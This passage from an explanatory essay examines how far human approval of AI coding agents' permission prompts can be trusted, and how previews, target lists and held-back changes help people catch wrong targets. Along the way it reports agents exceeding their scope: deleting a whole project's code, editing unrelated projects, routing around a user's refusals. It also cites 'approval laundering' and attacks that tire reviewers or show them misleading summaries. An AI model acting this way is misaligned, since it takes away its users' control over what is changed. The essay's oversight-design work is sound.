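Other counts are much higher. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites a later study of approach control that found errors in 6% of read-backs and that controllers failed to correct 92% of those errors. Differences in method may explain the gap. Pilots often leave out or reorder parts of an instruction, and controllers let this pass when the meaning is clear, so the rate depends on what the researcher counts as an error. Very few errors do any harm. Chen, Kopald and colleagues estimate that one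 read-back error in about 407,000 leads to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation.

Hospitals use read-back when a laboratory telephones an urgent test result to a ward. In 2004, Barenfanger and colleagues reported that it had exposed 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%. This suggests read-back is worth the few seconds it takes, though the figure includes only errors that someone caught.

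### The right words and the wrong object

A correct read-back shows that the listener heard the words, but it may not show which object the listener will apply them to. In one of the approach control recordings, the controller told an airline's flight 203 to turn ten degrees left and descend to 11,000 feet. The pilot of the same airline's flight 785 read the instruction back correctly and was about to follow it.

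Something similar happened in the tower recordings when flights 218 and 1018 of one airline were approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the nearer one to land, but the crew of the other accepted the clearance. The nearer aircraft landed without incident.

Only the flight number in these replies could reveal the mistake. Pilots replied 79 times in the approach recordings and 81 times in the tower recordings with a different flight number or name from the one the controller had used. About half of these errors went uncorrected in each set. Most of the mismatches were harmless because controllers can also identify an aircraft by its position and the pilot's voice, but the developer has no similar way to identify a branch she can't see.

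A correct read-back also doesn't guarantee the correct action. One pilot repeated a radio frequency accurately and then dialled a different one. Similarly, an agent can describe the right objects to the person and then act on different ones because its filter is faulty.

Read-back suits aviation because most of the words pilots and controllers use have only one meaning. "Heading 310" is the same direction to both, so a matching read-back confirms that they mean the same heading. "Old" has no fixed meaning, so a useful read-back of the developer's request would have to identify the branches themselves, for example by their names or the unmerged work they contain.

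## What a person's approval shows

When the agent asks a clear question and the developer answers "yes", it is natural to conclude that they mean the same branches. The reasoning behind that conclusion has several steps:

1. The developer read the prompt.
2. The prompt fixed the target set.
3. She compared that set with what she wanted.
4. Her "yes" expressed the result of the comparison.
5. So the agent's set matches her intended set.

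The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If each independently held 90% of the time, all four would hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The harness also receives only the click, so it cannot distinguish a careful "yes" from a careless one.

When a person says "yes" to an agent's request to delete branches, she authorises the deletion, however she reached her answer. Her "yes" may also be evidence that the agent chose the right branches, but that depends on how she reached it.

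### Reading the prompt

Long before AI agents existed, designers doubted that people read confirmation questions. Ray Duncan's 1991 review, *The Design of Everyday Things – Including Software*, repeats an exchange from the first edition of Don Norman's book. A user tells a computer to delete a file whose name marks it as their most important work. The computer asks twice whether the user is certain, and the user says yes both times. The user notices the mistake only after the file is gone. Duncan's explanation is that the user is already thinking about the next goal and answers almost automatically.

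In the revised edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) blames the timing of the question. People who have just requested an operation are usually certain that they want it, and they think more about the action than the object. The user in the story did want to delete a file, so they honestly answered yes to "Are you certain?"

Norman also describes when a confirmation does help. Suppose he means to type a capital W but accidentally presses the shortcut that closes a window. The confirmation box surprises him, so he reads it and cancels. Suppose instead that he means to close a window of temporary notes, but the computer applies the command to a different window. He expects a box, so he dismisses it unread and loses the work in the other window.

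If Norman is right, permission prompts should protect people better against the wrong operation than against the wrong objects. A developer who has asked an agent to delete old branches expects a prompt about deleting branches, so she has no particular reason to look closely when it appears, even if eight of the branches are the wrong ones. William Baude, by contrast, had asked for new page numbers, so a prompt to delete his syllabus would probably have startled him.

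He recommends making the object more prominent and the operation reversible. Similar advice later became standard. Microsoft's guidance for software designers suggests alternatives to routine confirmations, and notes that Windows usually deletes a file without confirmation because the user can recover it from the Recycle Bin.

Repetition also makes people less attentive through habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and fell further with later exposures. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues found the same pattern across a five-day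 working week.

A familiar warning may take less effort to process, so less brain activity doesn't prove that somebody missed its point. But *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which followed people for three weeks, found that they also heeded warnings substantially less as time went on. The decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. A permission prompt could also vary its appearance to get the developer to look, although a new colour or layout wouldn't give her any more information about the branches.

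### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reviewing them.

The obvious reply is that people should approve nearly everything if the agent is nearly always right. With *p* again as the chance of an error and *d* as the chance of catching it, and if people never refuse a correct action:

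approval rate = 1 − *p* × *d*

If an agent errs 3% of the time and its users catch every error, they approve 97% of its actions. Users also approve 97% if the agent errs 22% of the time and they catch 13.6% of its errors. The approval rate alone can't show whether people are reading what they approve.

To learn what a person's approval shows, one has to know which prompts deserved a refusal. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

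Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the research on habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

The study probably makes people look more careless than they would be with their own work. The testers worked in a disposable environment with none of their projects at risk, so they had little reason to refuse anything. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to justify replacing most manual prompts with its automated check.

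The study tested whether people caught clearly dangerous commands, which is different from testing whether they and the agent agreed on the target set. Anyone with the right knowledge can recognise such a command, but only someone who knows the project can see that a branch called "billing-draft" shouldn't be on a list of old branches. Mistaken targets could therefore be harder to catch than the testers' commands, although the developer also knows and cares more about her own branches than a tester does about somebody else's files.

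Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow it to use their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, 6.3% isn't the general rate at which approved actions go wrong. People may also use the two modes for different work, which could explain some of the difference.

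### What people say they do

People describe themselves as more attentive than the testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They could choose several answers about how they handle a request:

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
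| Read the request carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim it | 33.6% |
| Check the file it names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had been quite concerned about permissions at first, but said the requests all looked alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

Not all of this is carelessness, since it is sensible to save attention for risky and surprising requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This habit works badly when the agent has the wrong set of targets. Deleting 20 branches is risky enough to prompt a closer look, but it isn't unexpected, because the developer asked for it.

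### Whether the prompt fixed the target set

A developer can read every word of a prompt and still not learn what the agent will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that many prompts show a command but not its effect on files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action at all. For example, deleting the 20 branches may be safe only if a backup succeeded ten minutes ago, and the deletion prompt doesn't mention the backup. The same paper cites work on "approval laundering", where the agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved.

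People also give many approvals before a target set exists. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allow any command outright. Another 43% have rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

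A developer who writes such a rule has agreed to let a kind of command run. If the agent later writes a Python program that deletes 20 branches, the rule covers the program, but the developer has never seen the branches and may not know the program exists.

In interviews by Salerno and colleagues, people described agents doing things they had permitted but not intended. One person gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, and it had permission to edit every file it touched. Another person approved an action and got a different result from the one they expected. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should keep what an agent may do separate from what the user wanted it to do.

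An attacker can also exploit this premise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A careful reviewer who read such a summary would approve the action.

### Comparing the action with what one wanted

People often approve an action they never requested, even when the prompt is short and clear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 actions, and the other seven went beyond those tasks. Every prompt described the action in plain language and gave the relevant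 data, recipient or amount, so the first two premises probably held much more often than they do in a coding session.

The participants were in three groups. The first group approved or refused every action. The second saw only the actions that a model referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third first wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The table shows how often each group approved the unrequested actions when a prompt appeared.

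| Unrequested action | Every action prompted | Model chose the prompts | Own rules chose the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
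| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who wrote their own rules still let unrequested actions through. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, and just 16 to "never". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

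Their 67% is not directly comparable with the other groups' rates. Anyone who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people who did get prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even when the actions blocked by "never" rules are counted, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action.

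The approvals were less clearly mistakes. Someone who hadn't thought of travel insurance might be glad to be offered it, and the intended set includes whatever a person would endorse on seeing it.

Some of the approvals are hard to explain this way. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions, such as an assistant deciding to delete an old record that nobody had asked it to touch. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never", later chose "ask" for the whole category, and then got a prompt about the matching action. They approved it in 24 of these. Perhaps the details changed their minds, or perhaps it was easier to accept a proposal already on the screen than to refuse it. The experiment doesn't show which, but asking the same people a week later whether they were still happy with the action would help.

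The session had no real stakes and took about 11 minutes. The researcher added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. People who approved more unrequested actions didn't notice that they had less protection. Participants felt highly in control under all three arrangements, with no reliable difference between them, so an approver's sense of control is weak evidence of how well the approvals work.

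### Developers who compare at other times

Developers compare an agent's work with what they wanted, but often not when an approval prompt appears. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they had stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

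About half of them had caught an agent exceeding its scope, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Intervening this way works well for code edits, which are easy to undo, but may come too late for a deletion.

Wu and colleagues found no clear link between carefully reviewing an agent's code and carefully reviewing its actions. They asked developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and using the internet. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

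Developers who knew about the risks were less careful when approving actions. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve actions faster.

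Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That's plausible, but the survey can't rule out that people who read diffs are simply more cautious.

All of these answers are self-reports from the volunteers who remained after the researchers screened out nearly two-thirds of the submissions. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving something without close review can be reasonable if it is familiar or low-risk. For example, a developer can reasonably approve the fiftieth request to run the same tests without reading it closely.

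### What the "yes" expresses

A person may click "yes" for reasons unrelated to the target set. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Another interviewee often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who approve in these ways are deciding to let the agent continue, but they aren't judging whether it has the right objects.

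Earlier steps in the conversation can also affect whether a person approves. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had just answered an assistant's clarifying questions accepted more of its faulty answers.

Suppose the developer approves 40 requests on a Friday afternoon, several of them deletions. A harness that learns from her past decisions might then stop requiring her approval for deletions, making a permanent rule out of approvals she may have given with little care. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a stable preference.

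A refusal can be as hard to interpret as an approval. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. A bare "no" to a plan or a deletion doesn't show which part the developer objects to. If the agent assumes she objects only to the deletion command, it may delete the same branches with a different one.

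Some systems let people say more than yes or no. The Singapore Consensus report describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One only asks the user to approve an action, while the other lets the user change the action's details or add information before it runs. If a developer removes eight branches from a proposed deletion, that is much better evidence that she compared the proposal with what she wanted than if she had just clicked "approve".

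### How much an approval is worth

Approvals carry some information about whether an action is needed. In the simulated day, people who judged every action approved 94% of the actions their tasks required and 40% of those their tasks didn't require, so they were clearly telling the two apart at least some of the time.

The table uses the earlier formula for confirmations to estimate roughly how often the agent still has the wrong set after a person says "yes". It assumes that the agent has the wrong set one time in ten, that people never refuse a correct one, and that they catch errors at the rates found in these studies.

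| Who is approving | Errors caught | Risk after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the prompt | 0% | 10.0% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 9.5% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 8.4% |
| People judging every action in the simulated day | 60% | 4.3% |

These studies used dangerous commands and unrequested errands, so the developer's own figures could be quite different, but the range is still informative. A "yes" from someone reading 18 plain descriptions more than halves the risk, while a "yes" from a tester who has already seen 50 prompts hardly changes it.

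Approval may be worth more when people judge a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is probably true, since users see a plan before the work begins, when changing course is easy and they are still thinking about the goal.

But a plan also gives people more to object to. If a plan had 16 points and a user objected to each one 3% of the time, the user would reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) without reading any more carefully than before. Some rejections may also come from people who like the plan and want to add something to it. Anthropic doesn't report how often users catch a plan that is wrong, which would settle whether they read plans more carefully.

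How much a person's approval of a plan shows about the target set depends largely on how specific the plan is. A developer who is shown "Find stale branches, delete them from the server, report the result" has a fair chance to object to deleting from the server, but not to deleting any particular branch, because the plan doesn't name the branches.

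## Listing the affected objects before acting

Enumeration means showing a person each item the agent plans to act on before it acts. If the agent had shown the developer the names of the 20 branches, she could have objected to any of them. On seeing "billing-draft", she might have remembered that a colleague was still working on it. The advantage is that she wouldn't have needed to know that "old" has two meanings, or that the agent had picked the one she didn't intend.

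A restatement gives the person a condition (what philosophers call an intension), such as "no commits for 90 days", and leaves them to work out which objects meet it. The developer would have to recall the history of 60 branches to realise that this condition includes eight she needs. With a list, the computer applies the condition and shows her the branches that meet it (the extension), so she only has to recognise a name that doesn't belong.

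A list can also expose a faulty filter if the harness takes the names from the command itself. If the agent instead lists what it believes it is about to delete, the list will contain the same mistake as a restatement would.

A list of names doesn't show the rule the agent used to choose them, so a person could approve 14 Git branches that the agent had selected correctly only by luck. The agent should show the rule too, for example "14 branches with no commits for 90 days", followed by the names.

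### Previews in existing tools

Programmers could preview a deletion long before they had agents. For example, Git's command for deleting untracked files has a dry-run option that lists the files it would remove.

Many commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line language, have a similar option called WhatIf. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* demonstrates it in a folder of three files. When the command to remove everything that matches an asterisk is run with WhatIf, PowerShell prints the operation and full path for each file without deleting anything. One of the files is "importantfile.txt", a name that someone approving the command from its text alone would not have seen.

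A preview is only as reliable as the program that produces it. A PowerShell developer has to put a check around each change a function makes, and WhatIf won't report a change that lacks one. Marquette also warns that the setting may not carry over when one script module (a package of functions) calls another. The second module could then delete files during what the user believes is a preview. He advises people to pass the setting on explicitly, and to test it or assume it doesn't work. An agent that writes its own cleanup script with a "dry run" option can make the same mistakes.

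The Unix command "rm" removes files. According to the manual page for GNU's version, the "-I" option prompts the user once before removing more than three files or a folder with everything in it. The prompt gives the number of items in the command but not their names, and a folder counts as one item even if it holds 10,000 files. The "-i" option prompts for each file, so the user sees every name but has to answer every time. A third option prints each name just before removing the file, which leaves a record but gives the user no time to object.

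In SQL, the usual database language, a deletion has a condition that determines which rows it removes. People often run a SELECT command with the same condition first, which displays those rows without changing anything. This list can be incomplete, because some databases also delete related rows in other tables automatically. Somebody may also add a matching row before the deletion runs. A transaction solves the second problem by letting the user delete the rows provisionally, check what the database removed, and then make the deletion permanent or cancel it.

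Terraform, a program that creates, changes and destroys servers and other online infrastructure to match a written configuration, has a more elaborate preview. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that the program first compares the configuration with what already exists, then lists every object it would touch and the operation for each. In the tutorial's example, the user changes a secret key. The plan shows that Terraform can't update the object that uses the key and must destroy and recreate it. It ends with a count of "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Someone who expected a small edit would find out about the destruction in time to stop it. The plan still has gaps, because Terraform hides sensitive values and marks those it can't predict as "known after apply".

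| Method | What the person sees | When they see it |
|---|---|---|
| WhatIf | Each object and operation | Before a separate command that makes the change |
| "rm -I" | The number of items in the command | While the command waits |
| SELECT | The matching rows | Before a separate command that deletes them |
| Transaction | The rows the database has provisionally deleted | Before the deletion becomes permanent |
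| Terraform plan | Each object and operation, with totals | Before Terraform changes anything |

### Holding changes back until someone has seen them

Agents also run many scripts and programs that have no preview. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, presented at the SOSP operating systems conference in 2026, examined 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let agents do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. In 50 of the reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

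In 31 reports, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but anyone who approves it approves whatever the script contains. Some of these reports may also be counted under another cause, because the researchers allowed a report to have several.

Users permanently lost some or all of their files in 40% of the reports that made clear whether the files could be recovered. They noticed the loss at once in 83% of the reports that made clear when they noticed. The 83% figure is probably too high for agents in general, since people don't report losses they haven't discovered.

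The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has had a chance to see them. It works in four steps:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS stores any changes separately, leaving the original files as they were.
2. YoloFS shows the agent which files the command created, changed, deleted or renamed. To the agent, the changes appear to have happened.
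3. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to the state before the command.
4. The user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Holding back a command's changes differs from a dry run because the command actually runs, so the list contains what it did instead of a prediction. This also works for programs without a built-in preview. If the agent reads a password, holding back changes can't undo that, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

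To test YoloFS, the researchers made 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a tool for finding errors deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it to be a normal part of deployment.

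Misunderstandings are more like the three accepted cases than the eight reversed ones. The agent reversed changes that didn't fit the task as it understood it. An agent that takes "old" to mean idle for three months would expect 20 branches to be deleted, so a report of those deletions wouldn't make it suspicious. Only the developer could object, and the tests don't show how likely she is to do so, because a script played the user.

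The researchers also ran 112 routine file tasks, in which Claude Code had to wait for the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. These figures leave out the time a real person would spend reviewing the changes at the end. YoloFS also protects only files on the user's own computer, so it couldn't hold back the deletion of a branch on a server, although the researchers suggest that the same ideas might work for other systems.

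### What a list can leave out

A list of what the agent will delete doesn't show what it will keep. In the original example, the developer could read all 20 names carefully, remove the eight she needs, and still not notice that two merged branches are missing. To find them, she would have to remember that they exist. Similarly, an administrator who checks a list of accounts to close could fail to notice that a former employee's account isn't on it.

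The names on the list may also mislead her. GNU's manual warns about programmers who build software in a temporary folder and attach the computer's home folders inside it for convenience. Deleting the temporary folder then deletes everything in the home folders too. The junctions in the September case, in which a developer reported losing more than 48,000 files, worked much the same way. The "rm" command has an option that skips folders on a different filesystem, but the manual notes that this doesn't help if both folders are on the same one.

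For files, the list should therefore include the place where each path finally leads. For branches, it should at least separate those on the server from those on the developer's computer. She may also need other details to recognise a mistake:

| Branch on the server | Last commit | Last author | Work missing from main branch | Open pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fix-login | 5 months ago | Developer | None | No |
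| billing-draft | 4 months ago | Colleague | 9 commits | Yes |
| test-2 | 7 months ago | Colleague | None | No |

She can learn almost nothing from a name like "test-2", but "None" in the fourth column means she can delete the branch without losing work. The last column shows that deleting "billing-draft" would also close the colleague's pull request.

A harness can list only the side effects it checks for. It can query GitHub for open pull requests, but a script on someone else's computer may also download a branch every night, and nothing in the repository would show this. An empty side-effects column would mean only that the harness hadn't found any.

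Every extra column also gives her more to read. Five details for each of 20 branches make 100 entries, and people already approve much shorter prompts without reading them.

### How much of a long list someone has to check

Suppose the developer doesn't read the whole list but picks a few branches at random and looks at each one closely. Let *N* be the number of branches on the list, *k* the number of wrong ones and *n* the number she checks. If she recognises every wrong branch that she looks at, her chance of finding at least one is:

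1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* branches from *N*, and the fraction is the chance that all her choices are correct branches.

| Branches on the list | Wrong | Checked | Chance of finding at least one wrong branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| 200 | 8 | 10 | 34% |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 5% |

A quick look at the list works well when the agent has misunderstood the rule, because a wrong rule tends to produce many wrong branches. It is likely to miss a single exception, such as a branch needed for Monday's demonstration. To have a 95% chance of finding one wrong branch among 200, the person would have to check 190 of them.

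These figures are optimistic. If she recognises only half of the wrong branches she looks at, her chance in the first row falls from 95% to 69%. People also tend to check the top of a list, and if the agent sorts by age, the oldest branches may be the ones that really are finished. The harness could choose the five branches at random or, better, by which are most likely to be mistakes.

If she checks five branches, an average of two will be among the eight wrong ones. If she removes those two and approves the rest, the agent will still delete six branches that she needs. The agent should treat any removal as a sign that its rule may be wrong and ask what the removed branches have in common.

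Reading every name in a long list can take longer than the time it saves. At two seconds per name, 20 branches take 40 seconds and 200 take nearly seven minutes, which is more than the six minutes lost on average without any check in the earlier example.

### Searching for something rare

Even someone who means to read the whole list may miss a mistake, particularly if previous lists were correct. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied a similar problem by varying how often a target appeared when people searched displays that somewhat resembled airport luggage scans. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

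People can miss very rare items far more often than less rare ones, even when they are looking for many things at once. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

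Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among up to 17 other objects, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
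| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People used the key almost entirely to correct misses, so they had apparently noticed many of the tools a moment too late. A harness could therefore wait a minute before acting on an approved list and show the developer a cancel button during that time. Making her wait before approving may not work as well. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several remedies that have failed, including a forced delay before answering and showing half of the objects at a time.

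Another explanation for why people miss rare targets is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. Most of their analyses attributed most of the effect to mind wandering. If this is right, a shorter list may not help a developer who is thinking about something else, but giving her fewer lists to check might.

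It is uncertain how well any of this applies to lists of branches. The people in these experiments made hundreds of quick decisions about pictures that meant nothing to them, whereas the developer knows some of the branches and has a reason to care. Training doesn't remove the problem, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies in which radiologists and security officers also missed targets more often when they were rare. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a radiology study that found no such effect, and suggest that rarity may matter less when people spend longer on each image.

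In the running example, the eight wrong branches make up 40% of their list, but a list with anything wrong in it may be rare. If the agent gets 99 cleanups right and then misreads "old", the developer will see the eight wrong branches after she has learned to expect none.

### Asking a different question

The question people are asked can also affect what they find. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* had people pick the object most similar to the target in every picture, whether or not the target was there. With this instruction, rare targets were no longer harder to find than common ones.

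Becker and colleagues point out that this would be impractical at an airport, because people would pick out a suspect object in every bag. When other researchers then had people decide whether the object they had picked really was a target, the effect came back.

With branches, the agent could skip the second step. It could ask, "Which of these would you least like to lose?" instead of "Is this list right?", and keep the branch she names. A false alarm would then leave her with one leftover branch. If she named "billing-draft", the agent could see that it contains unmerged work and offer to keep the other seven branches that do too. She would have to consider at least some of the names to answer, although she could still pick one carelessly. This approach would work less well where leaving out any object does harm, as with the accounts of former employees.

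Another idea is to plant known targets among the real searches. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search displays for a T, which appeared in only 10% of the real trials. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 planted ones and told them afterwards where each one was. Airports in many countries do something similar by projecting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. In later experiments, the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones.

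A harness could occasionally add to a list a branch that clearly doesn't belong and see whether the developer removes it. It would have to keep that branch whatever she answered. However, an obvious decoy, such as the main branch, might train her to look only for obvious mistakes. Planted cases also aren't always the best use of people's time, since the breast screening study found that they didn't improve detection over having two people check each case.

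### Groups, counts and near misses

The developer doesn't have to find the eight branches one at a time if the harness puts them together. It can sort all 60 branches by whether the agent would delete them and whether they are merged:

| | Agent would delete | Agent would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 12 | 2 |
| Not merged | 8 | 38 |

She would expect 14 and 0 in the first row, and 0 and 46 in the second. The 8 is the number of branches on the deletion list that she didn't mean to delete, and the 2 is the number she did mean to delete that the list leaves out. The table therefore shows her omissions that she wouldn't see on the list itself. The four numbers are quick to read, and the table would be the same size for a repository with 600 branches.

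The table works because it uses a property the agent didn't use to choose the branches. If it had sorted them by age, every branch marked for deletion would have been over three months old and the rest younger, so she would have seen nothing odd. An agent that hasn't considered "merged" as a meaning of "old" has no basis for choosing that property to show. But a harness can check a fixed set of properties whenever an agent is about to delete branches, such as whether each branch is merged, who owns it, and whether it has an open pull request. It could then show the properties that divide the agent's set. If one person owned all 20 branches, for example, it wouldn't need to group them by owner.

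The list should start with the groups whose deletion would do the most harm. If eight branches contain work that exists nowhere else and 12 contain work that is already in the main branch, the harness can list the eight by name first and collapse the 12 into a count that the person can expand.

A total alone is less informative than a list. "Delete 20 branches?" would alert a developer who expected three, but not one who expected "a couple of dozen". Totals are most useful for catching mistakes of scale, such as a filter that matches everything. They can't show that the agent has selected the right number of objects but the wrong ones.

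Borderline cases are useful when the disagreement is over where to set a cut-off. In the repository described earlier, nine of the 20 branches have been idle for three to six months, and another seven, idle for two to three months, just missed the cut-off. Showing a few from each side would let the developer move the cut-off in either direction. The near misses are especially helpful because an ordinary list doesn't include them. But if she means merged branches, no cut-off is right, and examples around three months may only draw her into discussing the wrong rule.

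There is little direct evidence on how well people check such lists. One of the closest cases is the find-and-replace command in a text editor, which usually makes the user confirm matches one at a time or replace them all without seeing them. Miller and Marshall, in *Cluster-Based Find and Replace*, built a version that groups similar matches so the user can accept or reject a whole group. Their first user studies didn't fully support their expectation that this would make people faster and more accurate. Grouping can hide mistakes as well as reveal them, because someone who accepts a group of 50 matches may never look at the one that differs.

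Researchers have also studied how people find mistakes in database queries that a program writes from a plain-language request. The problem is similar, since a person who asks for "old customers" has to judge from the rows the query returns whether the program understood. But someone who gets the wrong answer from a query can usually ask again without losing anything, so they have less reason to check closely than a person approving a deletion.

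Apparently no one has published an experiment that measures how many known mistakes people catch in a list of objects an agent is about to delete. Such an experiment could vary the length of the list, the share of wrong objects and how the harness groups the objects. Until someone runs one, any value of *d* for a list (the chance that the list exposes an error) is a guess.

### Acting only on the approved list

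Even a careful check doesn't help if the agent then acts on a different set of objects. This can happen with WhatIf and SELECT because the preview and the deletion are separate commands. The deletion applies the condition again and may match objects that weren't there during the preview.

Terraform lets people avoid this by saving the plan to a file. When someone later applies the file, Terraform makes only the changes listed in it, even on a different computer. Without a saved plan, Terraform makes a new one and prompts the user to approve it.

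Terraform also rejects a saved plan that is out of date. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages, with a serial number that goes up whenever it saves a new version. The plan file contains the number from when Terraform made the plan, and if the current record has a different one, Terraform stops with an error. This check is stricter than necessary, because an unrelated change to the record also makes the plan stale. It also misses changes that somebody makes to a server without using Terraform, because the number doesn't go up.

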